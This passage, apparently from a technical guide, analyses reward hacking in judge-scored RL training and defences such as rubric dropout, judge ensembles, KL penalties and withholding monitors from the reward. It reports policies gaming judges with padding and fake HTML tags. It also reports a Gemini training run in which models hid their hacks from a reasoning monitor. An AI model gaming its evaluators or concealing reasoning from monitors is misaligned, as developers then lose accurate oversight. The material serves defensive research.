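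$w_k$ and $s_k$ are the weight and result of criterion $k$, as in the earlier rubric formula, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The program draws a new selection at the next step. Dropout needs no extra judge calls because the judge has already graded every criterion. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

To see what this does to a shortcut, let $\delta_k$ be a response's result on criterion $k$ minus its group's average. If each criterion stays in with probability $1-f$, the response's lead over its group has

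$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

If every criterion has a weight of 1 and $f = 0.5$, a response that is 0.8 above its group's average on a single criterion has an average lead of 0.4. So does a response in a different group that is 0.1 above average on each of eight criteria. But the first lead is 0.8 at half the steps and zero at the rest, while the second has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Training should therefore reinforce broad quality more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism, and the trick is still rewarded on average.

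The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, which averaged about 30 and 27 criteria respectively. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, supplied the rewards. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's responses to prompts from separate benchmarks. The reference judge costs at least 20 times as much per token. The researchers tracked two measures of exploitation. The proxy–gold gap is the training judge's score minus the reference judge's. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge passes and the reference judge rejects.

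Without dropout, the reference score of the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. Late in training, the science policy filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit.

The table gives the 8-billion-parameter results as percentages. Apart from the peak, each is an average over steps 400 to 600.

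| Subject | Dropout | Peak reference score | Late reference score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

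Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without. Across three model sizes, late scores were higher with dropout in eleven of twelve comparisons and tied in the other. However, nearly every setting was run only once, and the gain disappeared in the one repeat. With 50% dropout, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy averaged 26.2 in its first run and 23.1 in its second, against 23.2 without dropout. The medical gains could therefore be luck, but the 7-point science gain is probably too large for that.

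Too much dropout can hurt performance. With 60% dropout, the medical score was half a point lower than with none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. The opposite approach, which gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most, scored even lower (27.0), possibly because those are the criteria the policy is learning to game.

Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective, because a shortcut is still rewarded if any copy remains. With three copies and a dropout rate of 50%, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group as a unit, so all three copies are dropped together 50% of the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. However, the largest gain was measured against the weaker of two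 medical runs with ordinary dropout, and the stronger one beat both Block Dropout runs.

The method would do nothing for the cook, because he has only three constraints and the program always keeps three. It suits a long persona with dozens of criteria. It can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote, or correct a judge that wrongly marks the remaining criteria as met.

### Combining several evaluators

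When several judges share a decision, a mistake that only one of them makes has less effect. Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation. Around the same time, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles do not remove errors that all the models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) starts from this second result.

The earlier selection model shows the size of the effect. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and so does each judge's error. If the errors of $k$ judges have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the error in their average score has a variance of $\rho + (1-\rho)/k$. The share of a gain in score that reflects real quality is then

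$$\frac{1}{1 + \rho + (1-\rho)/k}$$

The last column below uses 0.39, the average correlation that Kohli measured between judges.

| Judges | Real share, independent errors | Real share, correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 59% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% |
| 9 | 90% | 69% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 72% |

When judges' errors are correlated, going from one judge to four achieves about two-thirds of the improvement possible from adding judges. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models converges on the true reward as it grows. However, models fine-tuned from the same base often make the same mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove them.

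Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on maths problems, using the average verdict of four models as the reward. The four were the policy itself (Qwen3-4B) and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but accuracy still rose at first and then fell as the reward kept climbing.

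A stricter rule rewards a response only if every judge passes it. Suppose three judges make independent errors, each with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Then 2.7% of failing responses would be rewarded, compared with 30% for one judge, but 27% of good responses would be denied a reward. If the judges tended to make the same errors, more failing responses would be rewarded. If they all used the same incomplete list, no rule for combining their verdicts would stop the cook's recital.

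Each extra LLM judge has to grade every response, which adds computation. Extra reward models can add less, according to *UMM-RM* (2025), because several can share most of one network, or a developer can average their weights into a single model. Neither method works for judges that a developer can use only through an online service.

### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty, a larger $\beta$ in DPO, fewer rounds and early stopping all limit how far the policy moves, but don't change what the evaluator rewards. In the selection model with one judge, where quality and error both have a variance of 1, the best policy under a KL penalty gains $2/\beta$ in score and $1/\beta$ in quality. Doubling $\beta$ halves both gains, so the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two however strong the penalty is.

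Limiting how far training moves the model from its starting point helps if the evaluator gets worse as responses become less like the starting model's. It works best against exploits that the starting model rarely produces. Suppose training changes only how often the cook delivers a recital. Raising recitals from 10% of replies to 90% requires a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats. Raising some odd speech from one in 100,000 replies to 90% requires about 10 nats. A limit of 5 nats would therefore allow the first change but prevent the second.

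The experimental evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. Liu and colleagues, who trained judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their largest score-only judge and found similar exploitation at every weight.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a better result. A small Qwen judge, which had the correct answers, graded solutions to maths problems from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty prevented most of this. Such strings are probably rare in the starting model's output, which may be why penalising divergence from that model worked so well here.

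Gradient regularisation, the paper's own method, also prevented excessive exploitation and gave better final accuracy. It penalises large gradients, which pushes training towards regions where small changes to the weights barely alter the reward. A weaker judge with gradient regularisation produced results as good as a stronger judge without it. But according to the paper, the method could encourage exploitation if the evaluator's false rewards lie in equally flat regions.

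*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) limits how far responses can move in the reward model's compressed internal representation, rather than constraining the probability of each token. This gives the policy more freedom to change its wording. The paper also provides a diagnostic for deciding when to stop training.

Early stopping saves computing time, and in the Rubric Dropout experiments it would have worked better than dropout. The science policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the average late in training with 50% dropout. Picking the highest of 30 checkpoints inflates that peak a little, but not by 10 points. Early stopping can also be combined with dropout, since the science runs with dropout peaked at least as high as the run without it.

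Knowing when to stop training is hard because the training judge's score keeps rising. A developer needs to check the model with a reference evaluator at regular intervals, or track an internal signal such as the self-internalisation gap. Dropout helps a developer who has neither. With repeated rounds of DPO, a developer can stop early by running one fewer round, though a habit as common as the cook's recital could spread in the first round.

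### Penalties for known exploits

Once a developer has seen a particular trick, they can subtract points for it, which can work if a program can recognise every form of the trick. But the penalty applies only to what the detector finds, so the policy can avoid it either by giving up the behaviour or by changing its form. If the developer penalises the cook for saying that he never learned his letters, the cook may start to complain that the print is all squiggles to him.

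Blocking one exploit only changes which one spreads, as long as another still earns undeserved rewards. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern that their judge wrongly rewarded, the policy found another in every run. A penalty can even encourage a different fault. In Nagori's experiments, penalising format increased copying.

Google reported a revealing accident in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are reward hacks, or ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

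| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's solutions suggest that it was cheating more, even though hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. Someone who counted only those terms might have concluded that it was cheating less. If hacks became 26% more frequent, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth.

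In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which supports the view that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning it. Cheng also notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the effect might be weaker in other models.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* shows why developers are tempted to train on the reasoning anyway. By reading a stronger model's reasoning, GPT-4o detected reward hacking in programming tasks far better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. Adding a reasoning monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents, but the paper claims this only for light optimisation.

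### Keeping some measures out of training

A monitor's reported rate for a fault equals the fault's true rate multiplied by the share of cases the monitor catches. Suppose 10% of the cook's replies contain needless remarks about his illiteracy and the monitor catches 80% of them, so it reports 8%. If it reports 4% after training, the remarks may have halved, or the monitor may now miss more of them. Both explanations are plausible if the policy loses points for every detection. But if the monitor doesn't affect the reward, the policy gains nothing by evading it, so a real improvement is more likely.

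The drawback of this protection is that a measure kept out of the reward can't directly improve the policy. The reward is best suited to requirements that a program or judge can check almost completely, such as the 120-word limit. Broader measures, such as readers' opinions or a count of stock phrases, are more useful for deciding when to stop training and which replies to read. If one of these reveals a fault, the developer can add a missing criterion or correct the training pairs instead of penalising whatever the measure detects.

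A developer who revises the rubric several times and keeps the version that readers like best is selecting on those readers' ratings, so the final test needs readers and prompts that didn't influence any of the revisions.
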